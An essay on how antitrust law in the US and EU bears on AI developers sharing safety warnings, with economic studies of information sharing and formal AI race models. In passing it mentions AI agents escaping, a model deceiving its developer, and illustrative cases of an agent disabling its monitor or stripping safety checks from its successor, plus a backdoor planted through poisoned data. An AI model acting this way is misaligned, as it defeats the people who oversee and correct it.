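A clearing house that collects incident reports from every developer will also learn a lot about their businesses. For example, a report that an unreleased model failed a safety test reveals that the model exists and is probably late. Sharing such information among rivals raises concerns under competition law (called antitrust law in the US).

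Suppose a developer plans to cut the price of its coding agent by 30% because it expects a competitor to release a better one in March. It then receives a warning that the competitor's model has failed a safety test and needs repairs until September, so it cancels the price cut. If its customers pay $100 million a month and would have used the agent just as much at the lower price, the cancellation costs them $180 million over six months, even though the two companies never discussed prices or agreed to anything.

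Sellers as a group do best if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by quietly undercutting the others. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes an argument economists have made since the 1960s, that companies can keep prices high together only if they can see one another's real prices and quickly spot a discount. Secret discounts therefore help customers. A company that knows how much its rivals will produce, or when they will launch, can also see that it has no need to compete harder.

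### What the law forbids, and what a command changes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes the two tests courts usually apply. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

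Courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason, but an exchange can still be illegal. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard-box makers that had told one another, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer, even though they had not agreed on what to charge.

An agreement among developers to delay their models is riskier, because a court could see it as a restriction on output, which is close to price-fixing. The agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. A developer that pauses by itself, or publishes a warning to everybody, takes much less legal risk because it hasn't agreed to anything with a rival.

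If the law requires a company to share a warning, nobody has to prove that the company's motives were pure. A court can still ask about motives when the law only permits sharing, because companies then decide whether to share, with whom and when. A legal requirement covers only the sharing it mandates, so it would not cover an agreement between two developers to postpone their launches after receiving a compulsory warning.

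When a newer statute overlaps with antitrust law, American courts try to apply both, so Congress should state that sending a required warning does not violate antitrust law. A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what they do under it. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to shield North Carolina's dental board, which was run mostly by practising dentists and had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. If California required sharing but left developers to run the clearing house, courts could refuse to shield them too.

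### When openness raised prices

Denmark's competition authority tried to lower the price of ready-mixed concrete by publishing what companies charged. Suppliers had official price lists but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged between 25% and 31%. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect real invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. It published each site's figures every quarter, with a lag of about three months, and hoped builders would use them to shop around.

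Albaek and colleagues report that the average price of the two grades rose 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose 1.9%. Around Aarhus, the second-largest city, companies' prices also moved closer together. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after noting that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

Neither a shortage of concrete nor higher costs is likely to explain the price increases. Danish construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, the plants made over 50% more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement got cheaper. The regional pattern also fits coordination. Prices rose most in Aarhus, where the published figures covered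 nearly the whole local market. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the figures left out half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

The evidence has gaps. The published series starts in January 1994, so it can't show how real prices were moving beforehand, and there was no similar region without published prices for comparison. Aarhus makes up about 70% of the national index. The average price of all Danish concrete did not rise in step with the two published grades, so companies may have raised only the prices that everyone could see.

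Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, was better able to separate the effect of disclosure from other factors. In 2012 Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Santiago joined in March and the rest of the country followed in stages until July. This staggered start let Luco compare cities already on the website with cities that had not yet joined, using data on six cities from 2010 to 2013.

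Stations' margins rose by 9% on average, so if the margin were a tenth of the pump price, drivers would pay 0.9% more. Luco also had data on where people had used a smartphone app to look up prices. Margins rose least where drivers searched most, and in some of those areas they fell. Disclosure let stations watch their rivals and let drivers find cheaper petrol, and the effect on margins depended on which group used it more.

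All six cities were on the website by June, so there were only three months when some cities were on it and others were not. The margins also include distribution costs, which Luco had to account for separately. Other studies have found the opposite effect. When Italy put up motorway signs showing the prices at nearby stations, petrol became about one euro cent per litre cheaper, roughly 20% of the stations' margins, according to Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices*. Two studies of the same South Korean price website, both cited by Luco, have conflicting results on whether margins rose or fell as more people bought smartphones.

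Luco also cites research on Perth, Australia, where stations have to tell the authorities the next day's prices. The stations took twelve years to learn to use the system to coordinate, so a regulator that checked after two or three years would have found nothing wrong.

### How AI compares with concrete and petrol

Frontier AI has some of the features that make coordination easier. There are few developers, they face the same rivals year after year, and a newcomer needs billions of dollars to enter. Some developers also share investors. aicentral's critical July 2026 commentary, *The “Safety” Cartel*, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27% and notes that Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic.

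But concrete is a fairly uniform product, while AI models differ and improve every few months. Developers would find it hard to agree on the right price for a model that will soon be out of date, and a developer that undercut the others could win a lot of customers. Most already publish their standard prices, although large customers may negotiate discounts. Developers compete largely on how good their models are and how soon they release them, so release dates, training plans and scores on unreleased models are more sensitive than list prices.

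A sharing duty is riskier than the Chilean website in one respect, because warnings about AI models would go only to competitors. Drivers could use the website too, and where they did, they limited the damage. AI customers could not use any commercial information in the warnings to find a better deal. This matters little for a jailbreak, which reveals nothing about prices, but it is a strong reason to keep business plans out of the system altogether.

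Safety cooperation can also weaken competition through the standards it produces. As aicentral points out, a company that helps decide how safe a model must be before release can influence when a rival's model counts as ready. A sharing law can avoid this by letting the clearing house describe failures but leaving release standards to a regulator.

### Where American law stands

American companies have had no general federal guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines from 2000. Those guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration, including one for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. That zone would not have helped much with AI, since a group that includes most of the leading developers would easily exceed the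 limit.

The two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by July. In October, Mondaq reported that the Justice Department was considering updated guidance. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust work, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was less welcoming. He said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out.

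Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but this often takes months. They can also register joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge it under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead notes that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint delay.

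Cybersecurity has clearer rules. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software. The statement did not cover prices, output or business plans. It also couldn't bind private plaintiffs, so Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under that law, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another counter them, for a cybersecurity purpose.

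As of 4 December 2026, the 2015 law was due to expire on 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a vote to do so failed in July. Congress could pass another short extension with its next temporary budget, which it also needs by 11 December.

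Even if Congress renews the law, it will still fit AI poorly. It would probably cover the internet addresses of hackers trying to steal a model, but it was not written for cases where a model deceives its own developer and there may be no attacker.

### Copying by distillation

Supporters of a new exemption most often cite distillation. In distillation, a laboratory opens many accounts with an AI company, often under false names, asks the company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had done this on an industrial scale.

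Each company sees only the part of the campaign aimed at its own models. Suppose a company investigates when 1,000 accounts ask similar questions. A laboratory that spreads 3,200 accounts evenly over four companies has 800 at each, so none of them investigates. If the companies shared what they saw, they would see all 3,200.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists information that developers could usefully compare, including account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other the prompt. But changing one word produces a different hash, so a careful copier can avoid a match.

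Sharing these signals also protects the companies' sales, so it worries competition lawyers. A start-up that sends thousands of questions to several models to compare them could appear to be copying them. If the companies jointly cut it off, it would lose all its suppliers at once, and a court might call that a boycott. A sharing law should let developers exchange the evidence but require each to decide alone whether to close an account.

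### The bill introduced in July 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would extend the 2015 law's approach to AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. Schiff's office lists Google among the supporters in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026).

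The bill would permit sharing, not require it. It covers six kinds of risk, and the examples in the table are invented.

| Risk covered by the bill | A warning it would probably protect |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or weaponizes AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Signs that a Chinese laboratory is copying several American models |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak that gets instructions for making a toxin |
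| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or people lose control of it, with a likely serious effect on security or public health | A flaw that makes an agent shut down a water plant's pumps |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or switch it off | An agent that disables its monitor |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | An agent that removes safety checks while training its successor |
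| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries | A poisoned dataset that plants a backdoor |

The list is fairly broad, but it leaves out ordinary misuse. For example, a jailbreak that helps people write fraudulent loan applications would probably not fit any of its six items.

Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, so only an insubstantial part of what they do could serve any other purpose. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had more likely than not met these conditions. Many safety methods would be hard to share under this test. The training recipe in the earlier example halved deception but also improved the model's coding, so competitors would have a second, substantial reason to want it.

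A company that receives information would also need "reasonable internal controls", such as the separate security team suggested earlier, to limit other uses of it. The bill's protection for sharing doesn't cover fixing prices, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanging price or cost information, but release dates aren't among the listed exclusions.

The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. An earlier version, which Latta offered as an amendment in the House in June, protected only exchanges of information to coordinate such delays. Under the July text, companies would first have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The notice would be secret, so customers and smaller rivals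 might never learn why several new models were late. The list of forbidden topics doesn't apply to these agreements either.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall. But the department might need months to investigate, and by then a three-month delay would be over. A better version would make each agreement expire after, say, 60 days unless the department renewed it, and would require publication of the notice once the danger had passed.

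The House referred its version to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), still listed that referral as the latest action in late August, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by 4 December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. If Congress does not act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the bill has sponsors from both parties.

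### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition. As in the United States, some conduct is illegal without proof of its effects. European law is stricter about sharing information, because a single meeting can be enough to break it. If a company hears a rival's plans and stays in the market, the courts presume that it used the information unless it can show otherwise.

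Shared information can weaken competition even if it doesn't include prices. In 1992 the European Commission stopped British tractor makers from exchanging detailed records of tractor registrations, which let the few large companies follow one another's sales. The Commission thought that in such a concentrated market, the exchange would remove the companies' remaining uncertainty about one another.

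Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A general exemption for joint research also exists, but it normally covers competitors only up to a combined market share of 25%, and it doesn't cover agreements to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the exemption's reasoning that research partners with complementary skills can improve products and lower prices. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but it appears to have issued no exemption or guidance specifically for sharing AI safety information.

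Under EU law, Article 101 doesn't apply to what legislation forces companies to do, but they remain responsible for how they use any choice it leaves them. The REACH chemicals regulation is a model for writing a data-sharing duty because it also bars companies from exchanging information about their production capacity, sales volumes or market shares.

### Does antitrust fear explain the silence?

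The best evidence that antitrust law discourages sharing comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. A Just Security article, written by people who helped develop the July bill, reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries as a central reason for not collaborating more. Companies that want an exemption, however, have a reason to blame the law.

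Enforcers and some lawyers disagree. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said real safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Companies have already cooperated without a new law, which gives this view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that those two and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation.

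A better test is what companies disclose when antitrust law is no obstacle. A developer faces little antitrust risk when it publishes the facts of an incident, and even less when it reports them to a government. Yet CNA found that developers had disclosed many of their agents' escapes weeks or months late. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits, rivalry or not having looked would explain those delays much better than antitrust law does. Cybersecurity provides similar evidence, since participation in the government's feed of attack warnings fell sharply after 2020 even though the 2015 exemption was in force.

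The two explanations can also work together. Suppose that sharing a flaw would earn a developer $100,000 in goodwill and cost $60,000 to write up. The developer would share it. But if sharing also carried a 0.1% chance of a lawsuit ending in $150 million of damages, the expected cost of the lawsuit would be $150,000, and the developer's lawyers would advise against it. With an exemption, the developer would share the flaw after all. But if the write-up cost $120,000, it would keep quiet with or without one. Because a developer gains so little from warning its rivals, even a small legal risk can stop it from sharing, and removing that risk will often not be enough.

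Fear of antitrust law therefore seems most believable as a reason for developers to avoid joint delays and joint action against copiers, where the legal danger is real. It is a poor explanation for silence about incidents. A duty to share would remove the antitrust concern for all the information it covers, because developers would no longer have a choice. They would need an exemption only for cooperation beyond that duty.

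### Safeguards to write into the law

The simplest safeguard is a list of topics that warnings may not include: prices, discounts, costs, customers' names, hiring plans, computing capacity, training schedules and release dates. The warning in the opening example could then describe the failed test and the conditions in which the model failed it, but could not mention March or September. If a date matters for safety, such as the day a flaw will become public, the developer can give that date without revealing the model's training or release dates.

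Some facts can't be removed from a warning without making it meaningless. One example is an exact score on an unreleased model, for which the earlier solution was to give competitors a broad band until release. Waiting for the release is better than waiting a fixed period, since companies apparently still found the Danish concrete prices useful even though they were three months old when the authority published them.

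Totals can reveal individual companies' figures too. If only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. American health-care guidelines, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, offered a safety zone for surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none supplied more than 25% of any statistic. With only about six frontier developers, one will often account for more than 25% of the incidents. When that happens, the clearing house should publish a range or combine data from several quarters.

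It also matters who receives commercial information that slips through. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studied petrol companies that shared detailed price data until an antitrust settlement cut one of them off. Competition then weakened, because the company that could no longer see its rivals' prices could more credibly stick to a high price. It is uncertain whether the same would happen among AI developers, but the result suggests that regulators should remove commercial details for everyone instead of excluding one recipient.

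A neutral intermediary helps only if companies can't use it to signal their plans to each other. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that distributed their fares. It alleged that the airlines had announced fare increases with future start dates, watched whether rivals followed, and then changed or withdrew them. The department said the airlines were negotiating through the fare system, and the case ended in settlements. An AI clearing house should therefore employ its own staff, pass on only technical questions and answers, and reject messages about what a company plans to do next. If engineers from several developers need to talk, someone from the clearing house should be on the call and keep a record.

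Finally, the antitrust authority should be able to inspect the clearing house's logs without waiting for a complaint. The logs would show who sent each warning, who opened it and when. If three developers raised their prices or postponed their models within days of reading the same warning, the authority could ask why. They may all have been fixing the same flaw, so the timing alone would not prove they had coordinated. The authority should start with an index that leaves out working jailbreaks, and open the full messages only when it needs them. It should also keep checking for many years, given what happened in Perth.

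## Whether sharing slows or speeds the race

Competition authorities want rival developers to know little about one another's plans. Some people who fear a race to build ever stronger AI would instead require developers to share their research, or even their models, with competitors. Their theory is that developers won't race for an advantage their competitors will also get.

To test that theory, it helps to separate three kinds of information. Safety methods make an AI model less dangerous. Capability levels show how strong a company's models are. Capability itself means the research and tools that make a company's next model stronger. Sharing any of these could slow the race or speed it up, for different reasons in each case.

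### Publishing nearly all AI research

AI 2040 is a scenario and policy plan that the AI Futures Project, a group known for detailed AI forecasts, released in July 2026. In its main plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other check how they use their computing power. AI 2040 compares four ways to handle research secrets.

| Approach | Who learns the methods | New training runs | Share of algorithms likely to leak |
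|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a secure site, while outsiders get redacted reports | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only people at the site, who cannot leave or send messages out | Yes | 14% |
| Halt | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | No new ones to leak |

The leak figures are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Even under total transparency, the figure stays below 100%, because some progress comes from huge training datasets, which are harder to pass on than ideas.

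Under total transparency, companies would still own their research computers but would keep them on campuses where American and Chinese monitors log the work. Anyone could ask to see code and experiments, or rent computing power there and test an unfinished model. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. The plan limits data leaving through the public channel to about one megabyte per second to make these secrets hard to smuggle out. That limit alone would not be enough, because a thief who controlled the whole channel could steal a one-terabyte model in under 12 days.

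One argument for openness is that it would weaken the race, because better algorithms are a company's main advantage over its competitors. For example, many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people notice a dangerous plan. A company might get a stronger model by letting it reason in a form nobody can read, and each company has a reason to try this before a competitor does. If everyone could see everyone's experiments, a company would know that no competitor was trying this, and it would gain little from a discovery that competitors could copy at once.

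A company required to share its discoveries might still gain from them. If it has more chips or better engineers than its rivals, it could put a published idea to work first, and a lead of a few months can be worth billions in sales. Openness has also sped up AI before. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

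The other approaches give up some openness to protect the methods. Filtered transparency leaves developers with more incentive to race, because competitors wouldn't receive everything the auditors saw. Algorithmic security protects discoveries best, but everyone outside would have to trust the auditors. A halt prevents new secrets, but also any benefit from new models.

The authors prefer total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Without it, officials deciding whether a training method was safe would depend on advice from the companies they regulate. If the evidence were published, academics and competitors could find mistakes in it. The authors accept that a secret project could use the published methods, that leading companies and much of the US government would resist transparency, and that companies might avoid tests whose results would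 embarrass them.

AI 2040 gives only limited support to the idea that openness alone slows a race. The governments it describes also restrict algorithmic progress directly, with transparency as a secondary safeguard. Without those restrictions, sharing would give every developer better methods, which they could use at full speed.

### Lending competitors the AI that does the research

Internal model transparency, a proposal from September 2026, would require a developer to let researchers at competing companies use an AI model once the developer starts using it internally. The developer could keep its methods, data and computing power to itself. The proposal would not need a treaty.

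The proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best scientific data. The first can use its coding model to build a better scientific model than the second's, so the second has to automate its own research or lose. If the second could use the same coding model, it could combine it with its better data and win. Each company would then prefer to let someone else pay for the next coding model, and all would invest less in automating research.

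Developers already guard their models from competitors. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. Access to each other's models would let competitors look for dangers in models that the public can't use, such as the internal OpenAI model involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

The proposal leaves open which companies would get access, who would choose them, and how to stop a developer from serving a weakened version or charging an absurd price. A law would also have to define when internal use begins, or a company could describe months of daily work as testing. Competitors with access could also copy much of the model's capabilities by distillation.

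The author also accepts that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first, by bringing lagging companies back into the race. More companies near the frontier would make it harder to agree on a slowdown. Coding models also earn a lot of money, so companies would keep improving them even if doing so gave them no research advantage.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how strong the incentive effect has to be. Suppose the leader's internal model triples the speed of its research, while the models of four followers raise theirs by half. Together the five companies do the work of 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9 unaided laboratories. If all five used the leader's model, they would do the work of 15, and would have to cut their effort by 40% to bring the total back to 9. Each company would then work at a speed of 1.8, down from 3 for the leader and up from 1.5 for the followers. That would be an improvement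 if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model. If the companies cut their effort by only 10%, the leader would slow down slightly and the followers would speed up by 80%.

### What economists know about leaky research

The claim that sharing weakens the incentive to do research long predates frontier AI. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analysed two firms that sell the same product. Each firm decides how much research to do, then how much to produce.

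The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the firms' combined output, *a* is the price at which nobody would buy, and *b* is how fast the price falls as output rises. Without research, each unit costs *A* to make. An amount of research *x* cuts a firm's own unit cost by *x* and its rival's by *βx*. The spillover *β* is 0 if the rival learns nothing and 1 if it learns everything. Research costs *γx*²/2, so *γ* sets how expensive it is, and each further improvement costs more than the one before. If each firm maximises its own profit, it chooses

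*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / (4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)).

Each firm also benefits from its rival's research, so its unit cost falls by (1 + *β*)*x* in total. The table uses *a* − *A* = 1, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2.

| Spillover *β* | Research by each firm, *x* | Each firm's research spending | Each firm's total cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.082 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.049 | 0.333 |
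| 1 | 0.143 | 0.020 | 0.286 |

Sharing weakens the incentive to do research. With full spillover, each firm does half as much research as with none and spends a quarter as much on it, but its technology advances just as far because it also gets everything its rival discovers. With a spillover of 0.5, firms do 22% less research than with none and advance 17% further. This pattern doesn't depend on the numbers in the table, because the total cost reduction depends on *β* only through (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*), which is the same at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5.

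If developers responded the same way, a law that forced them to share capabilities could reduce their research spending without slowing AI progress. That would be more efficient, but it wouldn't give safety researchers more time.

With full spillover, the firms would progress much faster if they planned their research together while still competing for customers. Each would do 0.4 units of research and cut its costs by 0.8, nearly three times as much as when they plan separately. Joint planning increases research only when the spillover is above 0.5. In their 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that the spillover is higher for general research than for work on a specific product, and higher among firms that cooperate. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* adds that information shared within a joint project also helps the firms' separate research. A clearing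 house for warnings therefore shouldn't grow into a joint laboratory for building stronger models.

The 1988 analysis leaves out a lot, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin acknowledge. It assumes that research only makes an existing product cheaper, and that it never fails or causes an accident. It includes no prize for finishing first, no newcomers and no foreign competitors. It also assumes identical firms, although *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) later extended it to firms of different sizes. Finally, it assumes that the firms' discoveries never overlap. If two AI laboratories would have found the same thing anyway, sharing it adds less to progress than the table suggests. Of these omissions, the prize for finishing first matters most for AI, and a separate group of formal models covers it.

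### Knowing how close a rival is

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, which models the race to build a transformative AI as a game between teams. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because taking care slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A number *η*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

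Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake the leader, the follower has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's level. Its chance of winning safely is then about *s* − *Δ*. If it accepts defeat, the prospect of a safe win by the leader is worth (1 − *η*)*s* to it, where *η* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can take more care until these two amounts are equal, at *s* = *Δ*/*η*, or until it reaches full safety. With enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With a lead of only 0.09, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

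Information can make this race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the average chance of a disaster is about 30%. If each also knows its rival's, the chance is about 38%. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less to gain from skimping on safety than one that knows it is nearly level with its rival. But if capabilities range only from 0 to 1, learning the rival's capability lowers the risk slightly, from 65% to 63%.

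The same formula applies to proposals to share capability itself. Sharing shrinks the lead *Δ*, which makes the leader less careful, but it may also make losing less bad for the loser, which reduces enmity *η*. If the lead falls by two thirds, from 0.45 to 0.15, enmity also has to fall by at least two thirds, from 0.9 to 0.3 or lower, or the race becomes more dangerous. Internal model transparency might reduce enmity a good deal, because a company that lost could still use the winner's model for research, though it wouldn't get the winner's customers.

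Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, states race for a military technology, and a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A score lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50.

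Their results qualify the earlier warning about openness. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, public knowledge is safer because weak followers learn that they are far behind and stop gambling. The race is always at least as safe when developers don't know even their own capabilities as when each knows only its own, but a developer that tests its models can hardly avoid learning how capable they are.

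Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The United States believed it was far behind and raced to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases show that the logic is plausible, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

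Leading AI developers often overtake one another, which suggests that a small lead doesn't yet decide the race. A small lead could become decisive if the first company to automate its research pulled away from the others, as supporters of internal model transparency fear. Sharing exact scores on unreleased models would then become more dangerous, at the same time as competitors became most eager to see them. This is another reason to give competitors only a broad score band before release.

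### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

The teams in these games choose a level of safety once and can't react to one another. Real developers can watch their competitors and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the stronger firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood stays the same or rises as the gap grows.

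A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *δ* with its rival's. If the danger from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *δ*), the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety can last. If the danger is above (1 − *g*)*α*, such an agreement can last, but an endless race can't. Between these limits, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With *α* = 2, *δ* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

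Between the limits, whether firms keep pacing depends on how quickly each notices that its rival has sped up. Suppose the danger is 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Pacing forever is then worth 0.400 to each firm. Secretly racing is worth 0.382 if the rival notices after 0.3 units of time and starts racing too, so the firm does better by pacing. If the rival takes a full unit to notice, secretly racing is worth 0.410, and the agreement collapses. The units are abstract, so these figures can't be converted into the number of months of secrecy a real agreement could survive.

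AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, which creates this kind of delay in what rivals know. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten it. Sharing capability levels would then slow the race, whereas in the 2016 game it could make the race more dangerous. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis can respond when a rival speeds up, so the rival's secret lead doesn't last as long.

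A firm in this game only needs to know whether its rival has kept to the agreed pace. An evaluator could report just yes or no, and the rival firm would learn much less about the size of the gap than from a test score. The firms would still need legal permission to agree on a pace, for the antitrust reasons in the previous section.

Better monitoring doesn't help if the danger is below the lower limit, because both firms then prefer to race even with perfect monitoring. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so they may tolerate a danger that is far too high for the public, and a sharing duty wouldn't change that.

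*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, covers a race in which a firm that stops can't restart. When the danger is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first.

### Free riding on safety work

Sharing safety methods carries less risk, and it can make pacing easier. Suppose shared methods raise the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.8 in Fudenberg and Koh's first game, with the other numbers unchanged. The danger level below which a race is guaranteed falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the level above which an endless race can't last falls from 1 to 0.4. A danger of 0.45, which used to guarantee a race, is now high enough to prevent an endless one. If the firms pace, AI advances at 80% of full speed, no faster than people learn to control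 it.

The game takes the speed of safety research as given, but sharing could reduce that speed if each developer relied on the others to do the work. In a 2003 study of the same problem in cybersecurity, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found that firms spend less on security when they share information about it, but can still end up better protected because each learns from the others' spending.

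Spending falls because each firm gets some protection from what its rival buys. Suppose two firms each want ten units of protection, and sharing gives each firm half a unit for every unit its rival buys. If each buys 6.7 units, it gets another 3.3 from its rival and has the ten it wants. Both save a third of the cost and are as safe as before. But neither counts the benefit to its rival, so both buy less than would be best for the two together.

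Gordon and his colleagues also found that each firm has an incentive to withhold its own findings while benefiting from everyone else's. A legal duty to share addresses that incentive, but it can't make a firm share a flaw it never looked for.

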